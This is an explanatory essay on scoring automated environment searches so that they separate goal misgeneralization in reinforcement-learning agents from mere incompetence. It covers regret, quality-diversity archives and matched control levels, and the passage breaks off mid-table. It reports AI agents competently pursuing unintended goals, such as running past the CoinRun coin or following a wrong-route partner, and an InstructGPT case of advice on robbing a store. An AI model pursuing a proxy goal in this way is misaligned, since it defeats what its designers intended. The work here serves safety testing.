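# Scoring automated searches so that they find competent pursuit of the wrong goal and not mere incompetence

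## Two ways an agent can fail, and how a search looks for them

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the one its designers intended. Researchers found many of the known cases by hand, by guessing what the agent may have learned, building a test environment around the guess, and watching what the agent did. An automated search could cover many more cases, because a computer can generate thousands of environments and run the agent in each one. The search needs a score to maximize, and the obvious one, how badly the agent does, can be just as high for an agent stuck against a wall as for one that travels efficiently to the wrong place.

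### A mouse in a maze

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a small grid world in which a simulated mouse moves through a maze and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In most or all of the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner. The mouse is trained by reinforcement learning. It acts, the environment returns rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the mouse so that actions that led to reward become more likely.

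Each particular maze, with its walls, starting square and cheese in fixed places, is a level. The mouse's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions in each situation. A policy usually assigns probabilities to actions, so the same mouse can take different routes through the same level on different runs. The return is the total reward the mouse collects in one run, with later reward usually counted for less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the average return of a policy π in a level θ. Written out term by term, it is

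$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t. The reward function R sets it according to the state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the state that follows. The number γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, cheese reached at step 10 is worth about 0.90, and cheese reached at step 100 about 0.37. A slow mouse therefore has a lower return than a quick one even when both always find the cheese.

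In this vocabulary, a goal is a reward function. The intended goal rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese. A reward function for reaching the top left corner is a proxy goal, because it calls for the same behaviour as long as the cheese stays in that corner. On such levels, a cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse collect identical rewards, so the rewards don't favour either one in training. To tell them apart, someone has to move the cheese, and even that can fail, for instance when the cheese lies on the only path to the corner. A distinguishing level is one where some behaviour that is best for the corner goal is not best for the cheese goal.

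### Breaking down, or going somewhere else

An agent may do badly in an unfamiliar level because it has lost its abilities, which is called a capability failure. Such an agent gets stuck, wanders, or repeats a memorized sequence of moves that doesn't work with the new layout of walls. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its abilities but gets a low return because it behaves as if the reward function were different.

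*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents competently pursuing the wrong goal. Its best-known case uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers altered the game so that the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still coped with the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Training on widely varied layouts had made the agent skilful, but it had not separated "get the coin" from "go right", because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

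Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also ran CoinRun. On their companion website, *Goal Misgeneralization*, they describe an agent that dodges the monsters, reaches the end of the level and stays there until the clock runs out, earning a total reward of zero. An agent that died at the first monster would also have scored zero.

The accompanying paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), tightens the definition by requiring that the agent still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. Under this rule, running past the coin would count as a capability failure if the agent did so because it could no longer reach coins. The definition does not require an inner representation of a goal, or anything like a desire. "Pursuing the corner" is shorthand for behaviour that does well when judged by whether it reaches the corner.

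Langosco and colleagues argue that the difference matters because incompetence leads only to accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to "visit arbitrarily bad states". CoinRun doesn't show this well, because an agent forgoes the same 10 points however it misses the coin. A 3D environment that Shah and colleagues describe is a better example. The agent there must visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing some for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot often walked the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the partner for one that takes the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it capably around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though its observations included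 them. It ended far below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have ended with 0 or 1.

The remedies also differ. Practice with inverted images might well fix the agent that got stuck, but more navigation practice would only make the follower better at following. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat a more general warning from Ngo and colleagues that making an agent's skills more robust without fixing its goal could worsen outcomes, because the agent would use the extra skill to pursue the wrong goal. They do not measure this effect, but the possibility is a good reason for developers to sort failures by type before training on them.

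### The search loop

An automated search for troublesome levels runs in a loop.

1. Propose a level, at random to begin with.
2. Run the agent in it, once or several times.
3. Compute a score for the level from what happened. The rule that produces the score is the fitness function.
4. Keep the level if its score is good enough.
5. Make a slightly altered copy of a kept level (a wall removed, the cheese two squares over) and return to step 2.

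In the pure testing version, the agent stays fixed and only the levels change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a closely related version in which the agent continues to train on levels drawn from those the search has kept.

The search's results depend on step 3. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) searched for failures of fixed policies. They point out that a pass-or-fail result gives a search too little guidance because it doesn't show which of two passing tests came closer to failing. They scored each test by the policy's accumulated reward and had the search minimize that reward.

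A loop like this tends to produce the same discovery many times. Quality-diversity search deals with that by keeping an archive of different kinds of solution and looking for the best of each kind. The usual algorithm is MAP-Elites, from Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user picks a few behaviour descriptors, which are numbers that describe what happened in a run rather than how well it went. The descriptors form the axes of a grid. Each new level goes into the cell that matches its descriptors if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring level. After many rounds, the grid holds the highest-scoring level found for each type of behaviour. The mutations in step 5 don't take the score into account, so according to *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024), MAP-Elites works best when a few numbers are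 enough to describe a candidate. But describing a maze on a 15 × 15 grid square by square takes 225 numbers.

For a simulated moon lander, Mazouni and colleagues sorted tests by the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. For a taxi in a grid city, they used the number of actions before picking up the passenger and the number from there to the drop-off. With 5,000 tests per search and a grid of 50 × 50 cells, MAP-Elites found about 30% more failures than random testing for a walking robot, up to 206% more for the lander, and up to 12% more for the taxi. These failures were crashes, falls, collisions and illegal moves, and the scoring did not measure whether the policy was steering towards something. The archive's variety could also be misleading. The researchers suspect that many of the lander's failures began with different landings but ended against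 the same edge of the terrain.

Robotics researchers now use this approach. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot arm's movements. The search varies 25 numbers that control the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and some colours. It runs the robot four times in each environment and scores the environment by the share of runs that fail, except that an environment where all four fail scores zero. The archive has 100 × 100 cells, and its axes summarize the model's internal activity at the start of a run. A comparison search that maximized failure without rewarding diversity found environments clustered around a few configurations, which is the repetition the archive is meant to prevent.

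### Three invented mice

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen to make the difficulty clear. Each of three trained mice runs 100 times in the same level of the maze, where the cheese is well away from the corner. A run ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or the corner, or when time runs out.

| Agent (invented) | Cheese first | Corner first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 3 | 2 |
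| B | 5 | 94 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 89 |

Agent A learned what its designers wanted. Agent B skilfully heads for the corner in nearly every run, while Agent C usually reaches neither the corner nor the cheese. B and C each fail to get the cheese in 95 runs out of 100, so any fitness function that depends only on how often the mouse gets the cheese gives this level the same score for both.

In practice a search usually examines one agent, which may fail in either way depending on the environment. The sphere-visiting agent behaved like C when its view was inverted and like B when it followed a bad guide. A search scored on failure would rate both types of environment equally. A quality-diversity archive helps a little. If the mouse's final position is one of the descriptors, corner arrivals and breakdowns will tend to land in different cells. However, the archive doesn't identify the cells full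 of corner arrivals as the interesting ones, and someone has to think of using final position as a descriptor.

Zhao and colleagues make an exception for environments where every run fails and score them zero, because they go on to train the robot on its own successes and so want environments it can sometimes manage. But a mouse that fails 95% of the time fails four runs in a row with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%, and each time it does, their rule would give this level a score of zero, for B as for C. The more reliably an agent pursues a wrong goal, the more likely such a search is to discard the level that shows it.

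Tables of this form exist for real agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in 8 × 8 mazes. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

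Real counts are less clear-cut than the invented ones. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent on its way to one object accidentally stepped on a second, invisible one about 20% of the time. In their 5 × 5 mazes, even an agent moving at random usually bumped into some object before time ran out. A broken agent's runs there would be spread over the first two columns instead of concentrated under "neither", so it would look more like a mouse with no strong preference than like C.

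Zhao and colleagues also encountered this ambiguity on a physical robot arm. When told to grab the bowl next to a plate, their original model frequently moved its gripper to an empty area up and to the right of the bowl. They attributed this to spatial patterns in the training data. The movement could be a clumsy reach for the bowl or a competent reach for where bowls had been in training, and a failure rate would include it as a failed trial in either case.

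### How much coaxing the known cases took

A search can only find levels of B's type if training produces agents like B, and there is little evidence on how often it does. Langosco and colleagues think the preconditions for B's failure are nearly always present, since real tasks demand varied training and complex environments contain many proxies, but they add that these preconditions do not guarantee the failure. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it occurs. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a plain-language account, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) invited others to investigate how likely it is in practice.

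Rohin Shah was more specific in the discussion of a follow-up post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, when a reader, Maximilian Kaufmann, asked how much "coaxing" the results had needed. Shah recalled that two cases had needed none: the sphere-following agent and InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. InstructGPT may not be a true case of goal misgeneralization, because OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so training may have rewarded such answers. Shah also recalled immediate success with a test in which DeepMind's language model Gopher asked pointless questions ("What's 6?") before doing a sum.

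The grid worlds took more effort. In one, the team wanted an agent that would keep collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Early versions ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster. Other versions never learned to plan a path and moved somewhat randomly. In a second grid world, the agents typically failed to learn the task until the team simplified it. Many other ideas never made it into the paper. For example, the team guessed that a language model that had learned to summarize news might invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. The overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", though it did sometimes invent facts.

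Several of these discarded attempts failed like agent C. If levels behave the same way, a search scored on failure will find mostly breakdowns and a few cases like B. This inference is shaky, because Shah was describing the work of setting up training in 2022, whereas a search starts from a finished agent. Once a mouse has learned to go to the corner, most mazes with the cheese elsewhere will expose this. Brown and Young's larger sample is also more encouraging. A single ranking of objects for each agent correctly predicted which of two objects it would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. But they changed only the objects, not the mazes, so the agents' navigation skill was likely to survive.

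A search with more freedom to vary the environment causes more failures. When Zhao and colleagues sampled environments uniformly from the full permitted range of their 25 parameters, the weakest of their three robot models failed so consistently that 3,200 runs turned up no environment where it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The failure rate does not distinguish breakdowns from steady reaches for the wrong place.

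## Low return and regret as scores

If walls completely enclose the cheese, every mouse fails in every run. The level has the highest possible failure rate, but researchers learn nothing about any particular mouse from it. A search scored on failure will move towards such levels if it can build them. Researchers can forbid impossible levels, or they can score the search on regret instead, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return.

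### Impossible, hard and unfamiliar levels

Gisslén, Eakins and colleagues (2021), at the games company Electronic Arts, saw a level builder drift in this way. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Procedural Content Generation*, they trained one agent to build a course of floating platforms, block by block, and a second agent to jump across it. When they stopped the jumper from learning and rewarded the builder for its failures, the builder converged on impossible courses, with gaps that the jumper kept falling into. When they let the jumper keep learning, it stopped attempting impossible jumps, and the builder settled on courses that were hard but passable. At the hardest setting, the platforms averaged 4.01 metres across, almost the smallest size the rules allowed, and the jumper still succeeded in 69% of runs.

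An agent under test usually can't adapt either, so its behaviour won't steer the search away from impossible levels. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) shows that the way to find a failure in the fewest runs, on average, is to run the agent repeatedly from the starting conditions x where its probability of failure, $f_*(x)$, is highest. In an impossible level, such as a maze with the cheese walled off, $f_*$ equals 1 for every mouse, so the most efficient search for failures would run that maze once, record a failure and stop.

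Designers of failure searches usually prevent this by restricting the levels. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. They took its starting poses from another trained agent's runs and left out any run that ended in a fall. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) imposed validity rules, such as barring other cars from the target space in a parking task.

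Such rules still allow levels that are very hard or unlike anything in training. Biagiola and Tonella describe earlier work by Ruderman and colleagues, in which a program altered mazes step by step according to how well an agent performed in them, and produced mazes that the training process could never have generated. An agent may fail in such a maze because it cannot handle the unfamiliar layout, much as the sphere-visiting agent got stuck when its view was upside down.

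### What failure searches have found

Failures of good agents are hard to find because they are rare. In tests by Uesato and colleagues, a typical humanoid agent trained for roughly 300,000 runs fell about once in 110,000 runs. To get a usable signal, they trained a neural network to predict failures, using records from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. For each test, they drew 10,000 random starting poses and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall. This search found a fall in a median of 33 runs, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing needed. For a simulated racing car, the median was 5 runs, about 198 times fewer than with random testing.

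In these experiments, a failure meant that the car hit a wall or the humanoid's head dropped below a fixed height. The method also assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to how the final agent fails, which looks doubtful for goal misgeneralization. A mouse trained only with the cheese in the corner has never failed in training by going to the corner. Its recorded failures come mostly from early runs, when it could not yet navigate well, and a predictor fitted to them would probably predict failure in mazes that are hard to navigate.

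Biagiola and Tonella turned a similar prediction into a fitness function. Their tool, Indago, can start from levels that the agent failed during training. It changes whichever setting most influences the predicted chance of failure, and keeps changes that raise that chance. They tested it on a parking car, a walking humanoid and a car on a winding track. For every 100 levels generated, the version that found the most failures averaged 27 in parking, 4 in walking and 42 in driving, compared with 13, 1 and 5 for the method of Uesato and colleagues. Another version found fewer but more varied failures.

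Biagiola and Tonella also checked whether these levels were possible. They resumed training each agent on the levels it had failed, and in every task the agent learned to complete them. This rules out impossible levels, but it would not distinguish the invented mice B and C, because more practice with the cheese away from the corner might well teach B to fetch it and C to find its way.

The failures they describe in detail are a car that ran out of time without parking at the right angle, a car that hit its neighbour, humanoids that fell, and cars that missed a bend. One humanoid nearly fell around step 120, recovered, and then fell at about step 200, which looks like a plain loss of balance. It is less clear why the parking car ran out of time. It may have been fumbling, or it may have been steering steadily towards a place where target spaces had often been in training, but nobody measured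 which.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), presents a method that tries the hardest settings first while spreading its tests evenly over the permitted range. The tester specifies these hard settings in advance. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, they are the most extreme starting positions and speeds. For an underpowered car that has to rock its way out of a valley, they are a standing start near the bottom. With agents that failed in fewer than 1% of random tests, the method needed about 63 tests on average to find a first failure for the pole, compared with 492 for random testing. For the car, it needed 444, compared with 2,177.

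Lin and colleagues confirmed that even the hardest levels were solvable. They defined failures as falls, crashes and time-outs, and found that many clustered in the same hard regions whichever algorithm had trained the agent. They attribute the clusters mainly to the task and little to the agent. This is consistent with agents lacking skill, although agents trained on the same levels could also share a wrong goal.

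Hard levels are a poor place to start looking for wrong goals. A corner-seeking mouse will ignore cheese two squares away down an open corridor, and that behaviour is easier to interpret than a failure in a long, winding maze. The even spread of tests would eventually include the open corridor, but the method does not prioritise it.

These studies show that a search can become thousands of times more efficient at finding failures without producing any information about whether those failures are breakdowns or competent pursuit of the wrong goal. A collision or a fall usually looks like a breakdown, but none of the researchers tested whether an agent was competently pursuing something else, and they chose tasks in which nobody had planted a proxy goal. The results therefore do not justify concluding that searches for failure find mostly breakdowns.

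### Regret

The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the best return that any policy could get there minus the return that π gets:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

As before, R is the intended reward function and V is the average return. The maximum is over all policies π′ and depends on the level. When the cheese is walled off, the maximum is zero, so every policy has zero regret.

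The table applies this to the three invented mice. It ignores discounting and assumes that the best policy always reaches the cheese when there is a path, so a mouse's return is the share of runs in which it gets the cheese.

| Agent (invented) | Failure rate, cheese reachable | Regret, cheese reachable | Failure rate, cheese walled off | Regret, cheese walled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 |
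| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 |

A search scored on failure would keep the walled maze and discard the open one for all three mice, including A, which does what its designers wanted. A search scored on regret would keep the open maze for B and C, but regret gives both mice the same score, as the failure rate does.

Discounting helps slightly. Cheese reached sooner is worth more, so a mouse that never collects it has more regret when the cheese is close. A search for regret therefore favors levels where a capable cheese-seeker would have succeeded quickly, whereas a search for failure favors hard levels. However, discounting also adds regret when a mouse is slow. With γ = 0.99, a mouse that always reaches the cheese, but takes 100 steps to reach cheese 10 steps away, has a regret of about 0.54.

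### Regret against a reference player

A computer can work out the best possible return exactly in a maze but not in a football match, where it can instead compare the agent with another player. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a quality-diversity search that makes this comparison for TiZero, a trained policy that plays simulated football.

MADRID's archive divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position. Another axis lists reference policies, other football-playing policies used for comparison. Each entry in the archive is a match situation. In every round, the program alters a stored situation and estimates TiZero's regret relative to the reference policy for that part of the archive. A situation with higher regret replaces the one already stored. The finished archive shows where on the pitch TiZero's regret is highest, and relative to which reference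 policy.

Using a reference policy's return in place of the best possible return can understate regret. In a single-agent task, the reference can never beat the best policy, so the true gap between the reference's return and the tested policy's return is never larger than the regret. If a perfect player could win a situation but none of the references can, this measure cannot distinguish it from an unwinnable one.

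Samvelyan's examples of TiZero's weaknesses include offsides. Roughly, football's rules penalize a pass to an attacker who is already behind the defence. A team that keeps making such passes may never have learned the rule, or it may have learned something like "get the ball to whoever is nearest the goal" and be doing it skilfully. In both cases, a reference policy that times its passes better would get a higher return. The archive can show that offsides are a weakness, but someone has to study the play to find out which explanation is right.

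### What low regret guarantees

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret to choose training levels, and they prove two theorems about the result. The theorems rest on a precise definition of a distinguishing level. Write $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

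A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the intended goal. Other policies that are best for the proxy goal may still do well in that level. For example, if two equally short paths lead to the corner and the cheese lies on only one of them, the level counts as distinguishing because some perfect corner-seekers will miss the cheese, although others will collect it.

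Now suppose that a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, that the share after deployment is a larger number β, and that all the other levels are non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary training looks for a policy with a high average return over the training levels, and in practice it stops at one within some small distance ε of the best. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy meets this standard in training, is the best possible for the proxy goal after deployment, and yet satisfies

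$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \beta C$$

where $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$ is the distribution of levels after deployment.

The proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in every level but, in each distinguishing level, falls more than C short of the best return on the intended goal. In training, this policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the policy can be within 0.01 of the best average return. If every level after deployment is distinguishing with C = 0.8, it falls more than 0.8 short. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training produces it depends on what the learning algorithm tends to learn, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model.

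The second theorem concerns a different training objective, called minimax expected regret. An adversary, meaning a program that picks levels, chooses the distribution of levels Λ on which the policy has the most regret, and training tries to make that worst case as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Any policy within ε of this minimum satisfies

$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

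for every distribution of levels that the adversary could have chosen. The reason is that a policy that can see the whole level could in principle behave perfectly in each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε everywhere. If the policy sees only part of the level, the bound needs an extra term for the regret that no policy could avoid.

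Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against an adversary that looks for low return instead of high regret can still lead to goal misgeneralization when the best possible return is low in some levels. For example, the adversary could keep choosing walled-off mazes where an agent that seeks the cheese and one that seeks the corner both get no return, so training would not favour either.

Both theorems are about training, but the second also has a consequence for testing a finished agent. If no level in the space has regret above ε, the agent doesn't lose more than ε of return on any level, whether by misgeneralizing or by breaking down. High regret on a level doesn't show which of these failures occurred, because the proof counts all lost return the same way, whatever caused it.

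In practice, the guarantee also requires that the adversary can reach distinguishing levels, for instance in a simulator, and that the reward function is reliable there. The adversary does not need to know the proxy goal. Reliability is a strong requirement, because distinguishing levels are by definition unusual cases that the designer may not have considered when writing the reward function. Where the reward is wrong, high regret may show only that the agent's behavior differs from what the mistaken reward favors.

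### Training on high-regret mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three maze tasks. The first, Cheese in the Corner, is the example used so far. In Cheese on a Dish, the maze also contains a dish, usually in the same square as the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is worth fetching. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time gathering more than it can use.

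The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried none and all. They then tested each mouse on 256 distinguishing levels. Ordinary training drew levels at random from the fixed mixture. The regret-based methods used one of two adversaries:

- *Prioritized level replay* samples levels from the same mixture, stores those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the mouse on them.
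- *ACCEL* does the same but also makes altered copies of the stored levels, so it can fill its store with variations on a rare find.

Each adversary needs an estimate of regret. The simpler estimator uses only the runs made so far:

$$\hat{G}_{\text{max-latest}}(\pi;\theta) = \hat{V}_{\max}(\theta) - \hat{V}_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta)$$

The first term is the highest return that the mouse has achieved in the level during training, and the second is the average return of the current policy. The other estimator, oracle-latest, replaces the first term with the exact best return, which a program computes by solving the maze. Few realistic tasks would allow this computation, so the results for oracle-latest indicate what a better estimator might achieve.

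With ordinary training, the mice misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests when fewer than about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. They did well on the proxy goal, so the failure was not mere incompetence. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues had earlier prevented it in CoinRun with 2%.

Regret-based training mostly needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of adversary and estimator worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked well below that. ACCEL with the exact best return worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. Prioritized level replay with the simpler estimator was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall, partly because it can only replay levels it has already sampled. Even when the training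 mixture contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization if its alterations could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

The levels the adversaries picked matter more to a search than the final scores. In all but one set of experiments, the adversaries picked distinguishing levels much more often than those levels occurred in the underlying mixture. A search for regret can therefore find misgeneralization without a description of the proxy goal. But the mazes were small, and the researchers had designed the level generators around a known proxy goal. In a richer environment, where agents often get stuck, the same adversary could fill its store with levels that the agent fails through incompetence.

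### Errors in the score

The exception was Keys and Chests with the simpler estimator. There ACCEL did worse than ordinary training, and its estimates were even more misleading than those of prioritized level replay, although ACCEL is the more flexible adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute the problem to the estimate of the best return. A distinguishing level has only 3 chests, so a mouse is unlikely to get a high return there by luck. If no run has gone well, the highest recorded return is low, and so is the estimated regret. The estimator therefore undervalued the distinguishing levels, which were the ones the adversary needed to find.

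A more consistent version of mouse B might reach the corner in all 100 runs and never touch the cheese. Its true regret is 1, but its highest and average returns are both 0, so the estimate is 0. Mouse C stumbles on the cheese in 5 runs, so its highest return is 1, its average is 0.05, and the estimate is 0.95. A search using this estimate would keep the level for C, which is lost, and discard it for B, which skilfully pursues the wrong goal. During training, an earlier, clumsier version of B might have reached the cheese by accident, and that recorded return would raise the estimate, but a finished agent in a newly generated level has no earlier returns to draw on.

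Any search that maximizes an imperfect score also selects for the score's mistakes. A level's estimated regret is its true regret plus an error, so the highest-scoring levels tend to have large positive errors. Trying more levels, or altering them more freely, gives the search more chances to find such errors. This is probably why ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage once its estimates were biased.

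Searches for failures have a similar problem. Biagiola and Tonella used the length of a parking run as a sign that the car had nearly failed. But a long run may only mean that the car started far from its space, and searches using this score found no more failures than searches using a plain prediction of pass or fail. Lin and colleagues found that a simulated moon lander got low rewards for some successful landings. Three search methods that relied on reward, including the MAP-Elites method of Mazouni and colleagues, needed between 567 and 616 tests on average to find the lander's first failure, while random testing needed 533.

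One safeguard is to use the low-compute score only to choose candidates, then check them directly. In the parking task, only 24% of the held-out levels that Indago's predictor marked as failures were failures. Biagiola and Tonella counted a failure only after running the agent in the level. This check catches levels that the score overrates, but it can't recover levels that the score underrates, which was the problem in Keys and Chests.

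To address that problem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to estimate the best return, much like MADRID's reference policies. But if that policy learned from the same levels as the agent under test, it may have picked up the same proxy goal. Two corner-seeking mice get the same return in every maze, so measuring one against the other would show no regret.

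## Separating lack of ability from a different goal

Regret compares a mouse's performance with that of the best policy for the level. But to distinguish mouse B, which heads for the corner, from mouse C, which is lost, a search has to compare what each mouse does with what that mouse is able to do. If a mouse has the skills a level requires and still doesn't go to the cheese, lack of skill is a poor explanation.

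### Able to do what, and shown how?

B is competent at reaching the corner but, judged by results, very bad at fetching cheese. Some definitions of competence include a goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) defines an agent as robustly capable if its policy stays optimal for a given utility function under every possible shift in its environment. By that definition, B is not robustly capable at fetching cheese but may be at reaching the corner, so whether B is capable depends on the goal used to judge it.

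*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives a looser definition. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. This allows for abilities that an agent has but doesn't use, but someone still has to decide what trying means for a neural network. Shah and colleagues instead provisionally call a model capable of a task in some setting if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training it from scratch. B would count as able to fetch cheese if a little training were enough. However, the definition sets no threshold for "quickly", and retraining a copy of the agent for every suspicious level would make a search very slow.

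General skills, such as moving without getting stuck, avoiding hazards and planning a route, are easier to test because they serve almost any goal an agent could have in a maze. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates the difference between skill and goal with an agent that plans using two learned models, one predicting what each action leads to and one judging how good the predicted states are. Errors in the predictions make the agent clumsy whatever its goal, while errors in the judgements make it competently pursue the wrong outcome. Many trained policies have no such separate parts, but a similar distinction applies to their behaviour. A mouse that takes a short route to the corner of an unfamiliar maze has shown that it can navigate, whether it was heading for the corner or for the cheese lying there. Testers can therefore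 check the skill without knowing the goal, as long as they use levels where the goals the mouse may have learned require the same route.

Evaluators can also examine skills one at a time. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* describes a 2023 program that queries an agent in a simulator to learn what each of its skills requires and causes. The resulting descriptions don't depend on any assumption about what the agent will use the skills for.

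Skill and goal can be hard to separate. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that judging whether a target is reachable takes skill. A mouse that wrongly treats the cheese as out of reach might settle for the corner and appear to prefer it. The problem is harder with language models, because the agent has to work out its target from text. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) lists forming the right local target as one of four capabilities, and counts settling on "a simpler proxy" as a failure of that capability. A search that used this list would, by definition, treat every wrong goal as a missing skill. The search's designers should therefore list the skills beforehand and leave out "choosing the right target".

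### Moving only the cheese

Matched levels differ only in the location of the goal object, the cheese. They share everything likely to make them hard, including the walls, the starting square and the length of the shortest path to the cheese. In the control level the cheese is where it was during training, and in the test level it is somewhere else.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues came close to this design. They made 122 levels with the same wall layout and starting square, each with the cheese in a different place. They ran a trained mouse for 512 steps in each level, then made a map by colouring each square according to the mouse's average return when the cheese was there. Mice trained with more advanced methods, or with more distinguishing levels, generally did well with the cheese in more of the squares. Some mice also had "blind spots", cheese positions they handled badly.

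The map keeps the walls and start fixed, but not the path length. Discounting hardly matters, since the researchers used γ = 0.999, which makes cheese 50 steps away worth about 0.95. But a mouse that navigates poorly will also fail more often at distant squares, so a far-off patch of low returns could reflect poor skill. Comparing only squares equally far from the start avoids this problem. If a mouse collects cheese from one corner 20 steps away but misses it at another square the same distance away, distance isn't the reason. The map is also based on few runs. A run can last 128 steps, so a mouse that never gets the cheese completes only four runs in 512 steps, and the researchers mapped just one of the eight mice trained under each set of conditions.

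Paths of equal length can differ in difficulty, because one may have more turns or pass more dead ends. Mirroring the whole maze avoids this problem. Cheese in the top left corner moves to the top right, and the route to it has the same length and the same number of turns. The generator in this task places walls at random, so a mirrored layout is about as likely to appear in training as the original and should be just as familiar. A cheese-seeking mouse should do about equally well in both versions, whereas B should do well only in the original.

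### Success in the control comes first

A search could build a control for every level it proposes and ignore any failure that the control doesn't back up. Write p(θ) for the mouse's success rate in the test level θ and p(θ₀) for its rate in the matched control. One possible fitness function is

$$S(\theta) = \begin{cases} p(\theta_0) - p(\theta) & \text{if } p(\theta_0) \geq 0.9 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

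The table applies it to the three invented mice and to a fourth, D, which navigates well but cannot recognise cheese outside the corner.

| Agent (invented) | Success in control | Success in test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, seeks the cheese | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| B, seeks the corner | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
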